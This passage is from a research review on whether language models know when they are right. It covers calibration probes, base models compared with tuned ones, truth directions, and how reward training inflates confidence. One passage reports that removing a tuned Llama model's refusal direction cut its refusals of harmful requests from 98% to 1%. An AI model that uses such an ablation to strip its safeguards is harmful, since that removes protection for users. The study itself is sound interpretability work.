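P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt included six general examples but no worked examples from the task itself. Typical answers scored close to 50%, and nearly all the arithmetic answers scored above that. The scores still separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably, so part of the problem was the cut-off, as with the true-or-false labels in earlier sections. Adding examples from the same task improved calibration more than it improved this separation.

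The model also judged an answer better after seeing several of its own answers to the same question. In one prompt, it read five sampled answers, two of which were "Thomas Jefferson", before judging whether "James Monroe" was the third president of the United States. Seeing the samples helped considerably on tasks with short answers, but less on programs and written-out mathematics. Some of the gain may come from counting, since an answer that turns up repeatedly is more likely to be right.

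Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. This limits self-evaluation, presumably because the weights that make a wrong answer probable also make it look correct. Kadavath and colleagues add that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what people say, so a high P(True) could reflect a common misconception.

### Predicting success from the question alone

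P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model will answer a question correctly, before it has proposed any answer. To train a classifier, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and marked them right or wrong. They added a "value head" to the model, an extra output that works much like a probe. It takes the model's state at the last token of the question and produces one number, which is converted to a probability.

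Suppose 20 of the 30 answers to a question are correct. The training set then contains 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". If the head outputs p for this question, its total loss is

−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where 20/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. The copies therefore act as a soft label, so the head learns to predict the share of correct answers rather than a yes or no.

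That share can be high without any specific knowledge. The researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked at random.

The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter classifier separated questions that the model got right more than half the time from the rest. It also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

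| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

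AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections. The classifier trained only on trivia worked well on trivia and arithmetic but did little better than guessing on LAMBADA and GSM8K. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to almost everything, so its Brier score was worse than if it had always predicted 50%. Training on the first four tasks fixed this and also helped on GSM8K, which was not among them.

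The main limit on this result is that Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model along with the head, so training could have created or sharpened the information the head uses. The experiment shows that a pretrained network can easily learn to predict its own success, but not that the base model's hidden states already contained the prediction.

The classifier learned more than a list of obscure topics, because its score also changed with information in the prompt. It gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the score to 78%, although training had included no such articles. Good hints for GSM8K problems also raised the score. Wrong hints raised it less, and hints taken from other problems lowered it.

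### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

Like other probes that predict success, the classifier may only have learned to judge how hard a question is. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then fine-tuned each model to predict its own success on trivia questions. On the test set, A correctly answered 650 questions that B got wrong, and B correctly answered 826 that A got wrong.

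| Classifier | Average P(IK) where only A is right | Average P(IK) where only B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each classifier gave higher scores to the questions its own model got right, whereas two classifiers measuring the same general difficulty would have agreed on which group was easier. But the differences are only 5.5 and 6.8 points, and each classifier was trained on its own model's record. An outside observer with the same record could also learn that one model was better at, say, sport than at opera.

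In a second experiment, the researchers trained both models to predict A's successes, and then trained both to predict B's. If a model has special access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own successes better than the other model does after training on the same record of successes.

| Starting network | AUROC for A's successes | AUROC for B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
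| Model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

Model B predicted itself better than model A predicted it, but A was no better than B at predicting A. B may have been a better starting point for the classifiers, which would hide any advantage A had in predicting itself. Averaging the two comparisons cancels any such constant difference and leaves a self-prediction advantage of about 0.013. Most of what the classifiers learned therefore seems to be available to a different model too.

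*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) found a larger advantage with a similar design. The models predicted properties of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. After both models were trained on records of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour, Llama predicted that behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. But the models did no better than a simple baseline before they were fine-tuned for the task, and the advantage did not extend to more complex tasks. The result supports the idea that models can learn self-prediction, but it isn't evidence about base models.

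### Evidence from unmodified states

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, give better evidence on what pretraining produces by itself. They studied the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B without changing their weights, and repeated the main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features:

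**h** ≈ **b** + a₁**d**₁ + a₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a fixed direction, and each a is the activation strength of its feature, which is zero for most features. The autoencoder learns the directions from ordinary text, without labels for the model's knowledge.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they then computed

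(share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it).

Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. The best features worked across all four entity types and came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*.

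These features may detect familiarity more than knowledge of a particular fact. A model might recognise a film's title without having learned who directed it. But the features do affect recall. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature, attention heads that normally retrieve facts about an entity attended less to its name, even if the entity was known.

The features also affected refusals in chat versions of the models. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature, which the researchers had found in the base model, made the Gemma 2 2B chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions. Post-training had apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. A separate "uncertainty" feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, but it came from a chat model and so is not evidence about pretraining.

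The model's statements reflected this signal poorly. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. The paper's main text does not specify whether this was the base or the chat version.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a more direct counterpart to P(IK). They averaged the hidden state at the end of the question separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, then used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. They did not change the model's weights. Of their six models, only Llama 3.1 8B lacks an "Instruct" or "Distill" label, so it is presumably the only base model.

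They trained its probe on TriviaQA and compared it with two alternatives. One was a classifier that used a numerical summary of the question from a separate model, and so had no access to Llama's hidden states. The other was the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that Llama stated when asked. The figures are AUROCs:

| Test questions | Hidden-state probe | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
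| TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.502 |
| Birth years | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.499 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.500 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.858 | 0.528 | 0.623 |
| Olympic medals | 0.680 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| GSM8K | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.540 |

Llama's stated confidence was useless for predicting success on most of these tasks, but its hidden states predicted it fairly well. This gap in self-knowledge appeared without any fine-tuning, though a base model is unlikely to treat a request for a percentage as a request to assess itself.

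On TriviaQA, the text classifier did better than the probe, so success there was predictable without the model's hidden states. The probe transferred better to the other factual questions and to simple arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence of a signal specific to the model. Llama's hidden states may instead represent difficulty in a more general way than the text summary does. Training a probe on a different model's states to predict Llama's success would help decide between these explanations.

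All three methods were close to chance on GSM8K. A model solves these problems in several written steps, so a probe at the end of the question reads the model's state before it has done most of the work. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a related difficulty in GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained reasoning model. At the model's highest reasoning setting, a linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for a nonlinear probe. Some information about success was therefore present before the answer, but a single direction did not capture all of it.

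### Why pretraining should calibrate meanings

How much a model's answers vary across samples also indicates its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers to trivia questions varied less when the model was right. On programming problems, this signal became less reliable in larger models, because they wrote many different correct programs. Variation in wording is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty about the answer.

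Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, deal with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. The probability of a meaning k, given a question x, is the total probability of all the texts z that express it:

P(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every z with meaning k.

They estimate this by sampling 50 answers. If the model names Paris as the capital of France in 35 of them, in any wording, its confidence in "Paris" is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions on which it has 70% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels.

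Pretraining scores individual tokens, so it isn't obvious why it should produce this. The explanation starts with what a miscalibrated model would lose. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could multiply the probability of every text in its favourite group by about 0.86 and raise the probabilities of all other texts to match, which would lower its confidence to 60%. The average saving in prediction loss per question would be

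0.6 log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.033 bits.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. Pretraining minimises that loss, so it should already have made any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

Whether this is easy depends on what the model can predict about its own answers. To lower the probability of every "Paris" answer, the model has to change the probability of the first word before it has written the rest. It therefore has to predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone, though it doesn't have to identify the correct one.

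This part of the explanation is less secure than the proof, because the researchers have only partial theoretical support for the claims that pretraining finds the easy adjustments and that self-prediction makes them easy. They tested the idea by adding a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models and training those weights to predict each model's own distribution of answers to GSM8K questions. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated.

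In more than 650 experiments on models from about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, whereas in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice results, calibration generally improved with size.

Calibration can also fail without post-training. Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts reached a different answer. This fits the theory, since a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

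The theory also does not guarantee calibration on TruthfulQA, because the benchmark's misconceptions are not a typical sample of pretraining text. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on it when the prompt listed the possible answers, so calibration can depend as much on a question's format as on its subject.

These results suggest that, for ordinary factual questions, a base model's distribution of answers already reflects much of its uncertainty. Taking only the most probable answer discards that information. If a probe recovers it, the full distribution may have contained it too.

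### What rewards do to confidence

Reinforcement learning can break this calibration because a reward for correct answers favours a different distribution. In an invented example, answer A is right on 60% of similar questions and answer B on the other 40%. If the model chooses A with probability s and earns one point for each correct answer, its average reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s).

| Probability of choosing A | Average reward | Average prediction loss |
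|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.97 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 1.77 bits |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | Infinite |

Always choosing A maximizes the reward, but the pretraining loss is lowest when the probability the model gives A matches A's 60% success rate. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so there is less reason to expect it to damage calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in three related versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had direct preference optimization, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. This suggests that the preference objective caused the change, rather than learning to follow instructions. Many other instruction-tuned models were also overconfident, though the theory implies only that such training can break calibration.

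Rewarding correctness may do little further harm to a model's calibration if it is already poor. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the average difference between confidence and accuracy before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. It rose from 0.173 to 0.186 for a Llama model and went from 0.259 to 0.258 for a Qwen model. The paper calls the starting models "base", but the Llama model appears to have been instruction-tuned already, so these figures do not measure the full effect of post-training.

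Yu and colleagues then added a reward for agreement among correct answers and disagreement among wrong ones. The error fell to 0.108 for Llama and 0.111 for Qwen, so reinforcement learning need not harm calibration if the reward accounts for confidence.

Some of the damage may also be easy to reverse. Kadavath and colleagues tested models that they had trained from their base models with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. These models looked badly calibrated on three sets of questions, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them. Temperature T changes the probability of each option i from its score zᵢ according to

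pᵢ ∝ exp(zᵢ / T).

With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a probability of 97% to 80%. The model's top answer doesn't change, so this correction can't close an accuracy gap between probes and generated answers. It suggests that preference training had exaggerated the model's confidence without erasing the difference in its confidence between easy and hard questions.

Adjusting the temperature may not work as well for the models that Nakkiran and colleagues studied. In a multiple-choice question, temperature affects a single choice among a few letters, but in a written answer it affects the choice of every token and can alter what the answer says. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that temperature cannot fix.

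### Detecting failure without knowing the answer

A model's hidden states can indicate that it will fail to answer a question without containing the correct answer anywhere. Ferrando and colleagues give one example using Wilson Brown, a fictional basketball player. A feature can mark his name as unknown, but he has no birthplace that the model could have learned. Even when the person is real, the hidden states can indicate that a fact is missing without containing it.

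On a true-or-false question, detecting an error can reveal the correct answer, because there is only one alternative. But if a model's guesses can be identified from its hidden states, the predicted chance that a guess is correct should be 50%, and reversing it would not improve those odds. The hidden states favor the opposite answer only if they indicate that the stated one is more likely wrong than right.

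P(True) comes closer to testing for the correct answer, since the model evaluates a specific proposed answer. But a good overall AUROC may show only that the model can tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, then answers a hard one ten times and gets it right once. If every answer to the easy question gets a score of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one gets 0.1, the AUROC is 0.90, even though the scores cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

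*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much this distinction can matter. It studies a model that runs the same layers repeatedly and reads the model's hidden states before the answer appears. In one check, using these states improved the prediction of success by 0.131 over a classifier based on word frequencies. Among answers to the same question, the improvement was only 0.044, which was within the margin of error.

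Another of the paper's results looks more like hidden knowledge. On 155 wrong answers, a probe trained to predict the model's choice picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option the model actually gave only 17.4%. But the model had answered each question several times and was usually right, so many of these errors may have been unlucky samples. When two answers to the same question differed, the probe matched each answer's own option only 54% of the time, no better than chance. The probe may therefore have been detecting the model's usual answer, which could also be found by taking the most common of several samples.

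## The same model before and after post-training

Researchers can study the effects of post-training by giving the same questions to a base model and to the post-trained version its developer made from it. Comparing one developer's base model with another's chat model reveals little about post-training, because the two also differ in architecture, size and training text.

### The paired design

The researcher splits the questions into a training set and a test set, fits a probe to each model's hidden states on the training questions, and scores both the probe and the model's own answers on the test questions. Each model needs its own probe, because post-training may move information about truth to another layer or direction, where the base model's probe would miss it. The researcher should use the same number of labelled examples and the same rule for choosing a layer for both probes.

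Prompts are harder to match between the two models. A base model does best with text to continue, such as a list of solved examples that stops before the last answer, while a chat model may do better in its own chat format. Each model should therefore get a prompt in a format that suits it.

In an invented example, the results might look like this:

| | Probe accuracy | Stated-answer accuracy | Gap |
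|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Tuned model | 81% | 70% | 11 points |
| Change | +1 | +10 | −9 |

Post-training made the model's answers considerably more accurate, which narrowed the gap by 10 points. It only slightly improved how well a probe could decode the truth, which widened the gap by 1 point.

A poor prompt for either model could reverse this conclusion. Suppose the probe accuracies stay the same and only the prompts change:

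| Prompts | Base answers | Tuned answers | Base gap | Tuned gap | Apparent effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 70% | 20 | 11 | Narrows the gap by 9 |
| Worse prompt for the tuned model | 60% | 55% | 20 | 26 | Widens it by 6 |
| Better prompt for the base model | 75% | 70% | 5 | 11 | Widens it by 6 |

The last row is more worrying for research on base models. If the original 60% came from a prompt that the base model did not treat as a question, post-training would seem to have narrowed a gap that the prompt had mostly caused.

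Using the same questions for both models also makes it easier to tell whether a change is larger than chance. For each question, let g be 1 if only the probe is right, −1 if only the output is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of g is the gap. The change in the gap is the average of

d = g(tuned) − g(base),

and its standard error is s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of questions. If s is 0.8, 400 questions give a standard error of 4 points, so a fall of 9 points is probably real. With 100 questions, the standard error is 8 points and the same fall could easily be chance.

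### Truth directions after tuning

Du and colleagues carried out the probe half of this design on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They computed a truth direction for each model before and after tuning by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. The directions before and after tuning were very similar. They then used each direction as a probe, training on five sets of statements and testing on a sixth.

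| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Tuned probe on tuned model | Base probe on tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, cities | 93.8% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Mistral, average of six sets | 86.3% | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Llama, cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Llama, average of six sets | 89.5% | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The base model's probe worked about as well on the tuned model as the tuned model's own probe did, so the truth direction exists before instruction tuning and remains after it. But a similar direction does not guarantee similar accuracy, since the Llama base probe scored almost 15 points higher on the tuned model's hidden states than on the base model's for the city statements. Tuning may have separated true and false statements more widely along the same direction. The difference could also come from a shift in the cut-off between them, because the formula Du and colleagues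 give for the probe has no constant that could adjust for one.

The shared direction also affects the answers of both models. Du and colleagues added it to the hidden states for false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and measured how far P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) moved towards the opposite extreme, on a scale where 1 means all the way. For the tuned Llama model on city statements, the effect was 0.88 with its own direction and 0.90 with the base model's. Across both families and all six sets, using the base model's direction instead changed the effect by at most 0.04.

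Moving whole hidden states between models gave a less symmetrical result. Du and colleagues repeated their experiment of inserting states from true statements into matching false ones, but took each state from the other version of the model. States from the base model almost always moved the tuned model's answer towards "TRUE", but states from the tuned model often failed to do the same in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts working while adding new ones that the base model cannot use. This is a good reason not to judge a base model with a probe trained only on the tuned version.

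Such insertions mattered at nearly the same positions before and after tuning. Maps of their effects in the base and instruction-tuned models had correlations above 0.98 for every set of statements. These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity, because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, and two maps that are mostly zero in the same places will correlate strongly. But the result also held for facts taken from the fine-tuning data, so it does not depend on testing facts absent from that data.

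Du and colleagues excluded one model, a version of Mistral with only supervised fine-tuning, from the probe comparison because its results were no better than guessing. In the insertion experiments, the same model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements about what Spanish words do not mean. The conclusion that post-training preserves the truth direction is therefore based on the models that could still do the task.

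Post-training changed how the models represent refusal much more than how they represent truth. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction had little in common with those of the tuned models. Removing the tuned Llama model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction from it only cut them to 95%. Post-training can thus introduce a new cause of withheld answers while leaving the truth as easy to decode as before.

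Du and colleagues did not report how often the models' own answers were correct, so their results include only one of the two numbers needed to calculate each gap.

### A signal about errors, but not about truth

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, compared base and tuned models on a different internal signal. His probe uses a hidden state partway through the network to predict the model's loss on the next token, which is high when the model gave the actual token a low probability. Much of this loss can already be predicted from the output, since a model that spreads its probability over many tokens usually has a higher loss. He therefore measured how well the probe's ranking of tokens matched their losses after controlling for the top token's probability and the length of the hidden state. A score of zero means the probe adds no information beyond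 those two measures.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.215 | 0.312 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.275 | 0.266 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.265 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.291 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.339 |

In six of the seven pairs, the base and post-trained scores differ by less than 0.04. The smallest Qwen model shows a larger rise, but its base score is also the least stable, ranging from about 0.15 to 0.25 depending on how much data Carmichael used to train the probe.

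Pretraining changed this signal more than tuning did. Pythia 1.4B's score fell from 0.314 early in pretraining to 0.106 at the end, even though the model became much better at predicting text. Pythia 1B, which has fewer layers, ended at 0.246. A weak internal signal in a chat model may therefore come from its base model, and only comparing the two models would show this.

Controlling for confidence and the length of the hidden state removed an average of 60% of the raw correlation across 14 models. Post-training changes confidence, so in a gap study, a probe of this kind without these controls could score differently before and after tuning even if the rest of the signal stayed the same.

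Carmichael also tested whether the probe could detect confident falsehoods on TruthfulQA. It performed close to chance, with AUCs of 0.499 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.568 for Mistral 7B and 0.556 for Phi-3 Mini. This is weak evidence against hidden knowledge, because all three models were instruction-tuned and the probe had learned from token losses on Wikipedia text rather than from true and false statements. A model that repeats a misconception common in its training text is predicting that text well, so a probe for prediction errors is unlikely to flag it. A probe trained on true and false statements might detect the fluent falsehoods that this one missed.

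The two signals also differ in Llama 3.1 8B. The base model scored only 0.093 on Carmichael's measure, but Du and colleagues found a truth direction in the same model that classified most statements correctly.

### Factual recall can get worse

Evidence from probes suggests that truth is about as decodable after tuning as before, or slightly more so. Stated answers change less predictably. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found that tuning made some models much worse at recalling facts in a competition task, which required models to complete facts from memory without search or further training.

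To choose a model, they asked candidate models for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes. They tried several wordings, sampled 8 to 12 answers for each, and counted the most common answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true value. Base models received text to complete, while tuned models received the same text and a chat version.

| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, completion | Tuned, chat | Correct answer appears in any sample, base → tuned |
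|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

The format is unlikely to explain the loss, since the tuned Gemma 3 27B lost about 30 points whether it completed text or answered in a chat. The loss depends heavily on how the developer tuned the model, since Gemma 2 27B is the same size and lost only 8 points. With 100 questions, differences of 5 to 8 points could be mostly noise.

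These scores are a little too high because Khalil and Mourad report each model's score with its best wording, which they chose using the same 100 questions. A model whose results vary more between wordings gains more from this. The loss was also largest for area. When Khalil and Mourad ran their whole system on all six kinds of fact in the competition and changed only the model's weights, tuning lowered the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.085 for each Gemma 3 model and 0.016 for Mistral Nemo. It did not lower it for Gemma 2 27B.

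Khalil and Mourad infer that the tuned Gemma 3 models forgot facts, because the correct answer often appeared in none of the samples. The models may have forgotten these facts, or they may still give the correct answers some probability. An answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from 12 samples more than half the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). Khalil and Mourad's "knowledge probe" samples outputs and does not read hidden states.

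A real probe would show which explanation is right. If probe accuracy on true and false claims about areas fell along with the answers, tuning would have damaged the stored facts, and the gap might not change. If probe accuracy held steady, the gap would widen by about as much as the answers got worse. That would be the clearest evidence yet that post-training cuts off access to facts the base model could state.

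### Resistance to false claims usually improves

Tuning had a more favourable effect when a prompt pressed the model to accept a falsehood. De Marez and colleagues tested 56 models from six families, including 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They gave each model a question with one true and one false option, then added a claim in favour of the false one, for instance from an expert or from a user who was "very sure". They measured the model's preference for the truth as

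S = log P(true option) − log P(false option).

If S equals S₀ without pressure and pressure lowers it by c, the answer flips when c is greater than S₀. A model's answer can therefore stay correct under pressure either because the model strongly favored the true answer to begin with (a large S₀) or because pressure has little effect (a small c). In an invented example, a base model has S₀ = 4 and c = 5, so its answer flips. The tuned model has S₀ = 14 and c = 8, so its answer stays correct even though pressure lowers S by more.

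The real results were similar. On items that both versions of a model answered correctly without pressure, tuning reduced the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. The typical tuned model had a much larger S₀ and also moved somewhat further under pressure. Relative to the spread of each model's margins, however, base and tuned models were about equally sensitive to pressure.

The tuned version's answers were harder to flip in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions were models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. The advantage was fairly consistent above 7 billion parameters, but tuning sometimes made smaller models' answers much easier to flip.

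These findings count against a simple version of the post-training view, in which training for approval makes models more willing to agree with falsehoods. They do not rule out that particular reward models have this effect, because the tuned models had been through complete post-training pipelines with several aims. The comparison also excluded questions that the model gets wrong on a neutral prompt, which are the main puzzle for the pretraining view.

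De Marez and colleagues did not probe hidden states. The larger tuned models would have a smaller gap than their base versions if probe accuracy under pressure stayed the same. It may not have, because false claims in the prompt can also change hidden states, as Schouten and colleagues showed in their experiments with denied facts.

### Probe and output in the same pair

None of these four studies reports both probe accuracy and stated-answer accuracy for a base model and its tuned version. Combining their results does not provide this comparison, because a probe result on statements about cities is not comparable to a score for answers about the areas of lakes.

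Laubrock's experiment with negated city statements comes closer. His probes were almost perfect in every model, so the gap must have narrowed when the answers improved after post-training, much as in the invented example at the start of this section.

The prompt may explain some of that improvement. The two Gemma 3 base models assigned most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False", so a better prompt might have narrowed their gap without changing any weights. Repeating the test with worked examples in the prompt would show how much of the improvement remains.

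Post-training does not always correct a misplaced cut-off. In the logic experiments by Villuri and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3 model had the same strong bias towards "YES" before and after post-training, and its margins ranked the conclusions roughly equally well in both versions.

The evidence suggests that post-training changes what models answer more than it changes whether a probe can decode the truth. This conclusion is tentative because the probe results come mostly from short, simple statements, on which base models already did well. Harder questions might show larger changes inside the network.

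### How clean are recent base models?

The paired design assumes that the base model shows what pretraining does by itself. This assumption is doubtful for recent models because their pretraining data may contain instructions, as Olmo 3's does, or the outputs of other companies' assistants.

Instruction data in pretraining would make post-training look less important than it is. In an invented example, a developer trains a model on ordinary text, then on text that includes instructions, and finally gives it post-training:

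| Stage | Probe accuracy | Stated-answer accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| After text with instructions (released as "base") | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| After post-training | 81% | 70% | 11 points |

A researcher who has only the last two models sees the gap narrow by 4 points. Learning to handle instructions may have narrowed it by up to 14 points, but most of that happened before the "base" model was released. The researcher could measure this earlier narrowing with a checkpoint from before the instruction data.

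A base model's training text may include answers written by an assistant. If rewards for approval taught that assistant to write agreeable falsehoods, the base model may learn to write them too through ordinary text prediction. A gap in such a model would still refute the claim that the model's own post-training is necessary, but not the broader claim that gaps ultimately come from rewards for approval, because those rewards could have affected the model through its training text.

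It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour alone how much assistant text it has seen. Du and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B began its response to 21% of harmful requests with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". It might have learned to do this from assistant conversations in its training data, or from text in which people refuse such requests. Whatever the source, the low similarity between the base model's refusal direction and the tuned model's suggests that the base model had not simply learned a weaker form of the same mechanism.

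Contamination is a bigger problem for some results than for others. It probably doesn't explain the losses that Khalil and Mourad found in Gemma 3, because instruction data in the base model's training should make it more like the tuned version. It is a more serious concern when a base model and its tuned version behave alike, as with the truth directions in Llama and Mistral. Those similar directions could come from pretraining on ordinary text, or from instruction data that both versions learned from.

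Older models help separate these possibilities. Pythia learned from text collected before chat assistants were common, yet it developed the truth encoding that Ravfogel and colleagues found, so ordinary text is enough to produce one. However, older models are weaker, and most lack a counterpart with modern post-training. Researchers could post-train an old base model in stages and record the probe's output and the model's answers after each stage. They would start with a model that had seen little text about chat assistants and have full control over the rewards, though the results might not carry over to much larger models.
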